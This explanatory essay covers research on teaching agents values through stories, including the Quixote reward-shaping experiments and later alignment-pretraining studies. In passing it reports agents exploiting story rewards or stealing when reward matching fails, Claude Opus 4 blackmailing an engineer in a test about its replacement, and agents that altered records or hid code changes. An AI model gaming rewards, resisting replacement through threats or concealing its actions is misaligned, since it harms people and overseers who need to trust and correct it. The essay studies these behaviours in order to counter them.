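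The grouping was good but not perfect. On 30 stories about fast-food restaurants, it scored 0.775 against groups made by hand, where 1 is perfect agreement. On 38 stories about cinema dates, which used more varied language, it scored 0.679. In both this study and the one on bank robberies, people corrected the groups before the program learned the order of events.

To learn that order, the program takes each pair of events and counts the stories that mention both. Suppose 20 stories mention queueing and paying, and 18 of them put queueing first. The estimated probability that queueing comes first is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9. The program also calculates its confidence in that estimate:

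confidence = *n* ÷ (*n* + *s*)

Here *n* is the number of stories that mention both events, and *s* is a constant chosen by the designer. With *s* = 2, 20 stories give a confidence of 0.91 and two stories give 0.5. The program normally keeps an ordering only if both numbers are high enough, though it can accept a weaker one if it makes the whole graph fit the stories better.

Some events never belong in the same story. In the bank robberries, John either hands Sally a note or pulls out his gun. Scheherazade finds such alternatives by calculating mutual information, which measures how much the presence of one event tells you about the presence of another:

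MI(*A*, *B*) = sum of *p*(*a*, *b*) × log[*p*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*))]

The sum covers all four combinations of *A* and *B* being present or absent. If half the customers in a set of stories pay only by card and the other half only in cash, two combinations have probability 0.5 and the other two have probability zero. The mutual information is then log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms, which is above the threshold of 0.05 that Li and colleagues set. Two events that always occur together also have high mutual information, so the program also checks that one event predicts the absence of the other. Card and cash meet both conditions, so the program would mark them as mutually exclusive.

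The events, their order and the exclusions make up a plot graph. The bank-robbery graph has 31 events and allows at least 149,148 different sequences, so the program recombines pieces of the 60 stories into many new ones. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, which describes the version of the method that Quixote uses, reports that the generated stories were about as good as simple ones written by untrained people.

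Scheherazade learns what is common in the stories. In the bank study, it discarded any group with fewer than four sentences. This filter removes many odd remarks and mistakes, but it would also remove a courtesy that only three of 60 writers mention, such as letting a frail customer sit down while she waits.

### From stories to a trajectory tree

Quixote takes the cleaned stories and arranges them in a trajectory tree, a branching record of every acceptable order of events. Take three short stories about the pharmacy:

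- enter, queue, pay
- enter, queue, ask about side effects, pay
- enter, pay

To add a story, the program starts at the root, follows an existing branch while the events match, and starts a new branch at the first difference. All three stories here begin with "enter". The third then goes straight to "pay", while the first two continue to "queue" before separating. The finished tree has six nodes below the root, including three labelled "pay", each reached by a different sequence of events.

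Somebody, or some program, then has to match each event to something the agent can do. The agent earns a reward whenever it performs an action that moves it to the next node of the tree:

reward = base reward × share of the original stories that contain the event

With a base reward of 10, the robot earns 10 points for paying because that step appears in all three stories. Queueing appears in two, so it earns about 6.7 points, and asking about side effects earns 3.3. The robot loses 1 point for an action that doesn't advance the story.

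Harrison and colleagues call this share the event's importance. It measures how often people mention the event, which may be a poor guide to how much they care about it. Harrison and colleagues warn that writers skip whatever seems too obvious to mention, and waiting in line could easily be one of those things.

A story also leaves out nearly all the physical detail. "John went to the bank" is one sentence, but an agent may need a dozen moves to get there. Reinforcement learning fills these gaps. Quixote uses a method called Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward it can expect after taking each action in each state. After every move it corrects the estimate:

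new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

The number α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. In Pharmacy World, α was 0.5 and γ was 1, so later rewards counted in full. Suppose the agent values a step towards the bank at 4. The step gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state where the agent values the best action at 12. The new estimate is 4 + 0.5 × (−1 + 12 − 4) = 7.5, so the agent becomes more likely to take that step again.

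### Why the tree has to be part of the state

If the state contained only the agent's position and what it was carrying, the story rewards would be easy to exploit. The agent earns 10 points for entering the pharmacy and loses 1 for stepping outside, so each trip in and out would gain it 9 points. An agent that kept doing this forever would score higher than one that bought the medicine and went home.

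Quixote prevents this by including the agent's current node of the tree in the agent's state. The first time the agent enters, it gets 10 points and moves to the node after "enter". After that, only "queue" and "pay" earn points, so if the agent goes out and comes in again, it loses 2 points and gains nothing.

The tree also distinguishes between the two robots at the pharmacy door, since the one that has paid is at a different node from the one that hasn't. The node keeps a record of early events, which can matter much later in the story.

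This makes the problem larger, since the agent may have to learn what to do in each part of the map for each node of the tree. The number of states grows in proportion to the number of nodes, so a tree with 827 nodes multiplies it by at most 827. Tracking 20 separate yes-or-no facts would multiply it by about a million. The tree stays small because it records only histories that occur in acceptable stories, so it has no node for an agent that has just robbed someone. That agent stays at its previous node and earns no more reward until it does something that belongs to the story.

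### Pharmacy World

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, first tested the method in Pharmacy World, which contains a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring medicine home. Strong drugs are better than weak ones, but buying them requires money and a prescription. To get a prescription, the agent has to be examined at the clinic or the doctor's office, and each examination has a 25% chance of failing. The agent can also steal what it needs.

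Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph by hand, without a crowd of storytellers, so the standard of good conduct in Pharmacy World came from the researchers. The graph generated 213 stories, which formed the tree of 827 nodes. The researchers also matched the events to the agent's actions by hand. Harrison and colleagues used the same tree in a longer study and said this let them test the new parts of Quixote separately from the story cleaning.

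They set the base reward at 10 because it worked, and everything that didn't advance the story cost 1 point. The agent trained for 200,000 episodes, starting with mostly random actions and gradually relying more on what it had learned. It then behaved acceptably in all three possible outcomes:

| Examinations | Chance | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| First succeeds | 75% | Clinic, bank, pharmacy, bought the strong drugs, went home |
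| First fails, second succeeds | 18.75% | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy, bought the strong drugs, went home |
| Both fail | 6.25% | Clinic, bank, doctor's office, pharmacy, bought the weak drugs, went home |

(The chances assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely.)

The last outcome is the most informative because the agent got the weak drugs, which the stories allow, even though it could have got the strong ones by stealing. The test was still fairly easy to pass, since Harrison and colleagues counted a policy as acceptable if it matched one of the stories behind the reward. The result shows that the reward worked as its designers intended under conditions they had arranged.

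The agent also did not learn to wait its turn. Georgia Tech's announcement describes a robot that would earn rewards for waiting patiently in line, but the published plot graph goes from "Go to pharmacy" to buying the drugs, with no step for waiting in line.

### Did the agent's behaviour look human?

Harrison and colleagues also asked people to compare replays of the agent with replays of two others. The naive agent earned a reward only for coming home with either kind of drug. The researchers programmed the human-based agent to do what the majority of three human players had done in the same world. Viewers saw two replays at a time and chose which agent acted more like a human, or said they were equal. In total, 83 people made 199 judgements.

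| Examinations | Quixote compared with | Quixote more humanlike | Other agent more humanlike | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First succeeds | Naive agent | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| First fails | Naive agent | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Both fail | Naive agent | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| First succeeds | Human-based agent | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| First fails | Human-based agent | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Both fail | Human-based agent | 8 | 20 | 5 |

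Quixote beat the naive agent in 74 of 108 judgements, or 69%. Viewers mostly rated Quixote equal to the human-based agent when the first examination succeeded and worse when an examination failed. All these patterns were statistically significant.

The agents differed after a failed examination because the human players kept trying for a prescription before they did anything else. Quixote's agent went to the bank first, which apparently looks odd. Its stories allowed either order, and reinforcement learning picked the more efficient one.

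When the first examination succeeded, Quixote's agent and the human-based agent did the same thing, yet 12 of 33 viewers said one of them was more humanlike. Small differences in the table therefore don't mean much, though the lead over the naive agent is too large to dismiss. The viewers were also asked about human likeness, not whether an agent had behaved well. People sometimes steal from pharmacies, so an agent could act like a human and still behave badly.

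### How the agent goes back to stealing

Harrison and colleagues matched every event to an action by hand, but a practical system would match some events imperfectly, so they tested the agent with deliberately flawed matching. They first removed one event at a time from the tree, as if the system had found no matching action. The agent still behaved acceptably after most removals, but it stole when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying the strong drugs or buying the weak drugs.

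These are the events with a dishonest shortcut, where the agent can take money or drugs instead of asking for them and completing the transaction. If the honest action earns no reward, the agent does better by stealing, which takes at least one fewer step. The method failed exactly where the agent had a choice between right and wrong, so it is less reassuring that most removals did no harm.

In another test, a program matched events to actions by comparing their wording, and some events matched more than one action. "Go to pharmacy" matched both going inside and going outside. This did no harm because the agent can never do both from the same place. "Buy strong drugs" matched both "Purchase strong drugs" and "Pick up strong drugs", so picking up the drugs without asking for them first, which is theft, counted as buying them.

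The pharmacy errand shows why both faults lead to theft. Keep the original 100 points for the medicine and the charge of 1 point per step, and add the rewards from the three short stories, 6.7 for queueing and 10 for paying. (Every route includes entering the shop, so that reward makes no difference.)

| Route | Original score | With story rewards | "Pay" missing from the tree | "Pick up" also counts as "pay" |
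|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the medicine | 92 | 92 | 92 | 102 |
| Push in front and pay | 89 | 99 | 89 | 99 |
| Queue and pay | 85 | 101.7 | 91.7 | 101.7 |

When the robot's actions are matched correctly to the story's events, queueing and paying scores higher than stealing. Stealing saves seven steps, so the story rewards for the honest route must total more than 7 points, and here they total 16.7. Without the 10-point reward for paying, they total only 6.7, and stealing wins by 0.3 points. Stealing also wins by 0.3 points if picking up the box counts as paying, because the thief then gets the 10 points too.

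Pushing in saves four steps, so the robot will queue only if queueing earns it more than 4 points. If only one of the three storytellers had mentioned the queue, queueing would have earned 3.3 points. Queueing and paying would then score 98.3 and pushing in 99, so the robot would push in front of other customers because two storytellers thought the queue too obvious to mention.

Whether the robot waits its turn would also depend on the length of the queue. If the queue were three steps longer, queueing and paying would score 98.7, and the robot would push in. A higher base reward would fix this. With a base of 100, queueing earns about 67 points, so the robot would wait in a much longer queue. But Harrison and Riedl know of no definitive way to choose the base reward. They expect their value of 10 to suit only Pharmacy World, and they leave setting it automatically to later work.

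Raising the base reward doesn't solve the problem of a false match, because it raises the reward for picking up the box by the same amount. The robot can still queue, collect the points for queueing, and then take the box without paying. Harrison and colleagues suggest weighting each reward by the program's confidence in the match. Suppose paying takes one more step than picking up, and the base reward is 10. With a confidence of 0.9 for "purchase" and 0.75 for "pick up", the rewards are 9 and 7.5. The difference of 1.5 makes up for the extra step, so the robot pays. If the confidence for "pick up" is 0.85, the difference is only 0.5, which is too small to make up for the extra step, so the robot steals the box.

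So whether the robot is honest can depend on how a program scores the similarity of two phrases, and "purchase strong drugs" and "pick up strong drugs" differ only in the verb. Quixote has no rule against theft. In Pharmacy World, the robot loses 1 point for any action outside the story, whether it commits a robbery or steps to the left. In a comment quoted in *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl acknowledged that Quixote has not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories.

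### Robbery World

Harrison and colleagues began using real stories from the public in Robbery World, drawing on the 60 accounts of bank robberies collected for Scheherazade. The simulation includes John the robber, Sally the teller and the police. Together they have 97 possible actions, and a single policy chooses for all of them. The simulation ends when John gets away with the money, is arrested or dies.

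Without stories, the agent found absurd shortcuts. When any ending earned a reward, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When the reward was for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with Sally or the police. Every human account included an encounter with at least one of them.

Cleaning turned the 60 stories into about 350,000 plots, most of them small variations in the order of events. A program then matched the plot events to the actions available in the simulation. It used word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Adding up the lists for the words in a sentence gives a list for the whole sentence, and the program compared these with the lists for the action labels:

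similarity(event, action) = average of cos(sentence, action label) over the sentences in the event

The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The program accepted any match above a threshold and dropped events that had no match. Each reward was a base value of 2 multiplied by the similarity, and any other action subtracted 1 point.

When the researchers matched the events by hand, the agent acted out a robbery that followed one of the plots. With automatic matching, the result depended on the threshold:

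| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | Behaviour after 500,000 training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Followed a plot, but the police never appeared |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much like the version matched by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Technically followed a plot, but with odd actions |

At 0.8, the program was too strict to match anything the police do. At 0.7, it missed the police's arrival and Sally taking the money from the register, but the agent learned to include both anyway. Reinforcement learning is supposed to fill gaps like these. At 0.6, the program accepted matches that made no sense. John could earn the reward for several unrelated events by showing Sally his gun, possibly including "John sees Sally", which no available action resembled.

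Harrison and colleagues count all of these policies as consistent with the stories, including the one at 0.6. They test whether the path through the tree is a plot from the training set, so they can't detect when an action has little to do with the event it stands for. They acknowledge that most people would probably find the behaviour at 0.6 unnatural. A robot that picked up medicine under the label "buy" would also pass this test, since its path would look like an ordinary purchase.

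In the simulation, the stories taught the agent how people expect a bank robbery to go, and it learned to commit one that way. Georgia Tech's announcement says that Quixote learns to act like the protagonist, who in these stories is John, the robber. The method rewards whatever conduct the chosen stories describe, so someone has to pick stories in which people behave well.

### What a physical robot would need

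Pharmacy World and Robbery World are simulations, and neither study used a physical robot. Harrison and colleagues intend Quixote to be trained offline, once for each environment. A robot for a real shop would therefore need a simulation of that shop accurate enough to include the ways the robot could misbehave there. According to Georgia Tech's announcement, Riedl considers Quixote best for robots that have a limited purpose but must deal with people to achieve it, and calls it a "primitive first step" towards general moral reasoning.

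A physical robot would also have to recognise when an event had happened. In Pharmacy World, the program counts the drugs as bought once the agent chooses the action "purchase" and the simulation carries it out. At a real till, the robot may hold out a card and the payment may fail. If it treats holding out the card as paying, it moves to the next node of the tree and leaves without having paid for the drugs.

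## What happened to learning from stories once language models could read?

Quixote could use only short, simple stories, and a person or program had to match each event to an action. Language models can read ordinary prose, which made two other uses of stories possible. Researchers first trained a model on a comic strip to judge conduct and used its judgements to steer an agent. Later they added stories to a language model's own training text.

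### A children's comic as a source of norms

*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used the comic strip *Goofus and Gallant* to build a normative prior, a model trained to tell socially accepted behaviour from unaccepted behaviour. The strip, long a feature of the American children's magazine *Highlights*, shows two boys in the same everyday situation, where Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. This effectively labels their actions as right or wrong, which most stories don't do. Riedl and Harrison, who built Quixote, were co-authors.

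The comic also shows what not to do, which is hard to teach by demonstration. A robot that watches its owner pay for her medicine never sees a theft, but a comic can show one and mark it as wrong.

Frazier and colleagues took the text of strips from 1995 to 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns, so that a model couldn't use the names to classify sentences. They labelled all of Gallant's actions acceptable and all of Goofus's unacceptable. This gave them 1,387 sentences, half for training and half for testing. The best of their four classifiers used BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT labelled 61.4% of the test sentences correctly before it was trained on the comic and 90.8% afterwards.

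Twenty people who labelled sentences from the comic scored only 81.8%. They were told to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, while BERT had hundreds of examples of what counts as acceptable in this particular comic. Their lower score therefore doesn't mean that BERT understood manners better than they did.

Because a prior is useful only if it works on situations that nobody has labelled, Frazier and colleagues tried their classifiers on plot points from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for fiction writers, and on summaries of science fiction films and series. Paid volunteers labelled these sentences, and the researchers kept those on which the volunteers largely agreed.

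| Test sentences | Share with the commoner label | Best score without further training | Best score after training on some of the new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* (555) | about 74% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction (445) | about 63% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

The shares in the second column are calculated from the error rates that Frazier and colleagues report. A program that gave every *Plotto* sentence the more common label would also score about 74%. The classifier did learn something that carried over, since its Matthews correlation was 0.34 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect labelling scores 1, but that is a weak result for a model meant to guide an agent in unfamiliar places. BERT did best on *Plotto* and another model, XLNet, did best on science fiction, so a designer with no labelled sentences wouldn't have known which to choose.

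Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier judges each sentence without its context. "He left the pharmacy with the medicine" could describe a customer or a thief, depending on whether he paid. The classifier lacks that information, which Quixote's trajectory tree kept. They also point out that the norms are American, and that anyone who swapped the labels would get a model that classifies Goofus's behavior as good.

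### Steering an agent with the classifier

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues connected the classifier to reinforcement learning agents in three small text worlds. Each agent reads a room description and picks from a list of actions. Paid participants wrote three sentences describing each action, and the classifier gave each sentence two scores, *N* for acceptable and *U* for unacceptable.

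The simplest way to use the scores is to change the reward. One agent received the task reward multiplied by *N*, and another received it multiplied by (*N* − *U*). Under multiplication, an action that earns nothing from the task still earns nothing, however kind it is. When every step loses 1 point, as in the pharmacy errand, multiplication can even penalize courtesy more than rudeness. A courteous step with *N* − *U* = 2 loses 2 points, while a rude one with *N* − *U* = 0.5 loses half a point.

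The third agent used policy shaping, which leaves the reward alone and adjusts the agent's choice at each step:

new preference for an action = old preference × (*N* − *U*)

Suppose a robot's preference is 1 for queueing and 1.5 for pushing in. When these preferences are converted into probabilities in the usual way, the robot pushes in 62% of the time. The published formula multiplies each preference by *N* − *U*. If *N* − *U* is 2 for queueing and 0.5 for pushing in, the preferences become 2 and 0.75, and the robot queues 78% of the time. However, the formula works properly only with positive preferences. Subtracting 2 from both original preferences makes them −1 and −0.5, which still gives a 62% chance of pushing in. But multiplying these by the same values of *N* − *U* gives −2 and −0.25, which raises the chance of pushing in to 85%.

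The three worlds set the task against good conduct in different ways:

| World | Task | Agent without the classifier | Agents with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Get ready for a match, with optional chances to help teammates | Skipped the optional actions | The *N* agent and the shaped agent spent about 40% of their actions on them |
| Superhero | Stop a bank robbery, which is quicker with violence | Favoured the violent route | Both changed rewards led almost always to the peaceful route, and shaping led to it more often than not |
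| Clerk | Stamp forms in a post office, where helping anyone loses a chance to score | Almost never helped | Only the shaped agent helped much, and it earned about 40% of the best task score |

In Clerk World, which is set in a post office, the shaped agent took two to six times as many helpful actions as the others throughout training. The setting resembles the pharmacy queue, where waiting one's turn also takes time that could go toward earning the task reward. However, the shaped agent stamped so few forms that it might not be useful as a clerk.

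The agents could be only as good as the classifier, which made some strange judgements. On average, it leaned towards "acceptable" for annoying teammates and making fun of others, and towards "unacceptable" for walking south. Results also depended on wording. With two of the three sets of descriptions, the agent with the (*N* − *U*) reward strongly preferred the peaceful route in Superhero World, but with the third it mixed peaceful and violent actions. The Playground result is also hard to interpret, because "normative" actions there include any optional action that doesn't ruin the main task, which would seem to include annoying a teammate.

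Work on learning from stories is now mostly of historical interest. A current language model can judge an action in light of what came before it, and robot constitutions depend on that ability. But the model's judgement is itself based partly on the stories in its training text.

### Stories in the training text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers often follow this with a shorter stage on better text, called midtraining. Then, in post-training, they use example conversations and feedback to turn the model into an assistant.

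Much writing about AI describes machines that deceive their makers or seize power. A language model trained on it and asked to behave as an AI might therefore predict that an AI would do such things, and then do them. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If it happens, stories about well-behaved AI might make models behave better.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first controlled study of this idea. They trained models of the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about an AI in a difficult situation. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly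 in the other's.

The models were tested on 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the AI has to design its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or to the AI's own goals while hiding this from the people who check it. In every question, the misaligned option is tempting because it would help an AI pursue many different aims.

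For 2,671 of the questions, Tice and colleagues generated 14.9 million documents about similar situations, with an average of about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad examples per question. The documents took the form of science fiction, news articles, research papers, lectures, textbook chapters and film summaries, among others. They generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbook material.

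The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training come from tests in which the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Questions with documents | Questions without documents | With documents, after post-training | Without documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
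| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. They cut the misalignment rate from about 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents. Bad examples raised the rate from 45% to 51%, but had no clear effect on questions without matching documents. Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI, perhaps because many of the good examples show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

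The good examples still helped after post-training, but the effect of the bad ones reversed. The model that had learned from documents about misbehaving AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Timing matters, because adding bad examples only near the end of training left the rate at about 42% after post-training, worse than with ordinary text. Good examples also worked when added late. A final stage with a tenth as many synthetic tokens brought the rate after post-training to 9.4%, about the same as using them throughout.

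Post-training alone can also produce low scores. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size from another group, chose the misaligned action 7.7% of the time on the questions with documents, slightly less often than the best model in the table above. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two models differ in many ways. But the documents improved on one particular training recipe, and they may add less to a better one. They also lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

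### Do the gains reach realistic tasks?

One objection is that the test questions are too similar to the training documents. A model that has read 2,800 accounts of an AI making the right choice in some situation should do well on a question about that situation. Tice and colleagues can reply that the gain was just as large on questions without documents. But those questions had the same two-option format and the same author, and covered the same kind of risk, so although they fairly test whether the model memorised particular scenarios, they are a poor test of how it would behave on a job.

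OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a harder test. Tomek Korbak and his co-authors took a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and trained it on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI. A second copy got 230,000 documents about misbehaving AI, and a third got neither. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The team left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the effect of the documents.

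On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models came out in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions without matching documents. In the chat tests, which included conversations selected because they tend to draw out deception, the models trained on good and bad documents mostly scored about the same, and both matched or beat the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good ones. Training on any documents about AI safety may therefore have mattered more than how the AI in them behaved.

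On average, the differences disappeared when the models were tested as software agents on tasks that included coding problems they could pass only by cheating. OpenAI calls the results early and negative, and says 340 million tokens of documents may not have been enough.

Anthropic reports better results with a different kind of story. Its work began with a test in which an AI working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and has the chance to blackmail an engineer. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces this mainly to pretraining. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do.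 In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then had a model write fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other test situations. Training on 14 million tokens of them reduced misalignment significantly. Training on a larger set that combined such stories with other documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned than the others throughout later reinforcement learning.

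The 14 million tokens are far fewer than OpenAI used, so the amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference. The reinforcement learning that came afterwards might explain it, since Anthropic's targeted harmlessness while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding. Good examples may give later safety training a better starting point, but their effect may fade when later training has a different goal. The two companies also used different models, documents and tests, so nobody can settle this by comparing their reports.

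Anthropic says that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have had perfect scores on the blackmail test, but stories alone can't explain the scores, because the company also changed its example conversations and training environments, and trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the test. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by its models. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes agents in simulated workplaces that altered records or hid a code change, so passing the blackmail test doesn't show how an agent will behave elsewhere.

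### Long fiction and short documents

A side experiment by Tice and colleagues is discouraging for people who hope to teach values through literature. They tried two collections of longer fiction in midtraining. The first was 5,219 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The second was 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character. Neither collection worked nearly as well as the short documents on the misalignment questions.

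The rewritten stories averaged about 169,000 tokens and the new stories about 12,000, compared with roughly 740 for the synthetic documents. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people, so a model has to read a lot of text for each decision the AI makes.

The short documents and the fiction differed in subject as well as length. The short documents dealt with the same high-stakes choices as the test, while the fiction mostly dealt with other matters. Tice and colleagues say this similarity may be the main reason for the gap, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too weak to apply a lesson from Huck's story to a question about its own successor. The Anthropic result partly supports that explanation, since stories unrelated to the test did help a larger model. A fair comparison would train the same model separately on short and long versions of the same events.

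### Good conduct and the reasons for it

A story in which a robot queues and pays doesn't show why it does so, just as watching the owner queue didn't show which value she was acting on. A model that learns only the behaviour could act differently when nobody is watching.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that the reasons given for a model's preferences can affect what else it comes to prefer. They trained two copies of a model on the same examples of preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before this training, one copy had read documents that explained the preferences by a belief in affordable goods, while the other had read documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

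The designer can therefore include the reason in the story. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down a chance to misbehave, the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, produced the same improvement.

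Explanations also made rules harder to misuse. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned rules without explanations misused them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%. On the errand, a robot given only the rule "never delay the patient's treatment" might use it to justify taking the medicine without paying.

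The experiments support the claim that a model's behaviour carries over to new situations better when the examples it learns from include reasons. They don't prove that the model has the motives it describes. It may have learned that people expect an AI to give such reasons, and OpenAI says that training on these documents may make models better at recognising a test.

A model must also connect the good character with itself, because a reader can admire a good character without behaving like them. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to make this connection by inserting notes in the assistant's voice into about 10% of the documents used in pretraining. The notes average about 53 tokens, and each responds to the preceding text in the first person and refers to a written list of values. For example, a note after a news report about a pharmacy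 robbery might explain why the assistant wouldn't help to plan one.

Their main models had 3 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the notes from the start followed the written values better than models that got them only at the end. They also made better choices in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, where late notes didn't help. Late notes worked at least as well for resisting users who try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. This partly conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that good examples can come late in training. However, the documents in that study matched the topics of its test, and late training may be enough for familiar questions but not for new ones.

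In a smaller version of the experiment, a model with third-person notes scored about the same for following the written values as a model without notes. Most stories are in the third person, so training on them may not help much either, though this is only indirect evidence because the notes were comments with no plot. The first-person notes helped in the moral dilemmas only when post-training used conversations in the same style, and Minder and colleagues haven't tested whether the benefit survives reinforcement learning.

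### What this means for a robot's planner

None of these experiments tested a robot, though many robots now use a language model to decide what to do next. Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, Minder and colleagues used questions and attempts to trick the model, and the OpenAI and Anthropic experiments involved only conversations and software agents. The results show that training text can change which action a model chooses or describes, but not what happens when that model directs a robot.

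The documents about well-behaved AI also cover different subject matter, mostly deception, shutdown and the pursuit of power, and Tice and colleagues found that they had little effect on broader personality traits. A planner could refuse every chance to escape human control and still cut in line ahead of a sick customer. Stories about robots on ordinary errands would be the natural thing to try, preferably ones that include the robot's reasons.

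Further training could undo some of the benefit. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, which weakened the values of every model, though those trained on the notes from the start kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored most of what the models had lost. A company that adapts a language model to plan a robot's movements may face the same problem, and this remedy would be easy to test.

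## Why are stories one candidate among several?

Stories have changed what simulated agents and language models choose to do, but so have rules, demonstrations and comparisons. The case for favouring stories goes back to Riedl and Harrison's 2016 paper. They did not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People's values are too many for anyone to list.
2. A culture's stories carry those values, mostly without stating them.
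3. A machine can extract the accepted patterns of conduct from the stories.
4. It can match those patterns to its own actions.
5. Acting like the protagonist is therefore acting acceptably.

The fifth step reads like a conclusion, but it needs a premise of its own, namely that protagonists behave well.

### Values that nobody can list

The first premise depends on the world being open-ended. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that the world contains infinitely many undesirable outcomes, so a capable agent can defeat the purpose of a set of rules without breaking any of them. Wu and Lin add that moral judgements depend on the situation, so a hand-designed reward may stop being valid when the situation changes.

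This is a good reason not to rely on a list, but it doesn't single out stories, because any collection of stories is finite too. A robot constitution needn't be complete either, since a language model can apply "do no harm" to a case the constitution's author never considered. A defender of stories can reply that the model learned to do this from training text full of stories. But that text is also full of news reports, manuals and arguments, and it is hard to say how much the stories contributed.

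In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) objects to embedding fixed values in AI. She considers static documents such as constitutions insufficient because a society's norms change and AI systems have to adapt. A robot that learned from stories only once, before it left the factory, would have the same problem.

### What stories leave out

Riedl supports the second premise by pointing to how children learn. In the World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?* (2016), he says that fables, novels and other literature give children examples of proper and improper behaviour. In Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno finds the idea sensible because writers use fiction to experiment with social values. These arguments make the premise plausible, but nobody in the debate measured it, and Georgia Tech's 2016 paper presents it as a hypothesis.

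People tell stories about unusual events, so stories are a poor guide to how often things happen. Suppose 2 out of every 1,000 visits to a pharmacy involve a robbery. If people write about half of the robberies and one in a thousand of the ordinary visits, every 1,000 visits produce about one story of each kind. Robberies then make up 0.2% of the visits but half of the stories.

Scheherazade's designers avoided this problem by asking people to describe one particular activity, since someone who agrees to describe buying medicine probably won't describe a robbery. People will still skip the obvious steps, though. This also makes it difficult to use stories to teach machines common sense, a possibility Riedl discussed with Conn in *Ethics And Creativity In Artificial Intelligence*, because writers rely on their readers to have common sense already.

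The bias towards trouble can be useful. Writers rarely mention an orderly queue, but they may well mention a customer pushing in and the others complaining. A designer could therefore ask for accounts of bad visits as well as good ones. The machine would then have to work out which behaviour people disapprove of in each story.

### Average behaviour and the choice of stories

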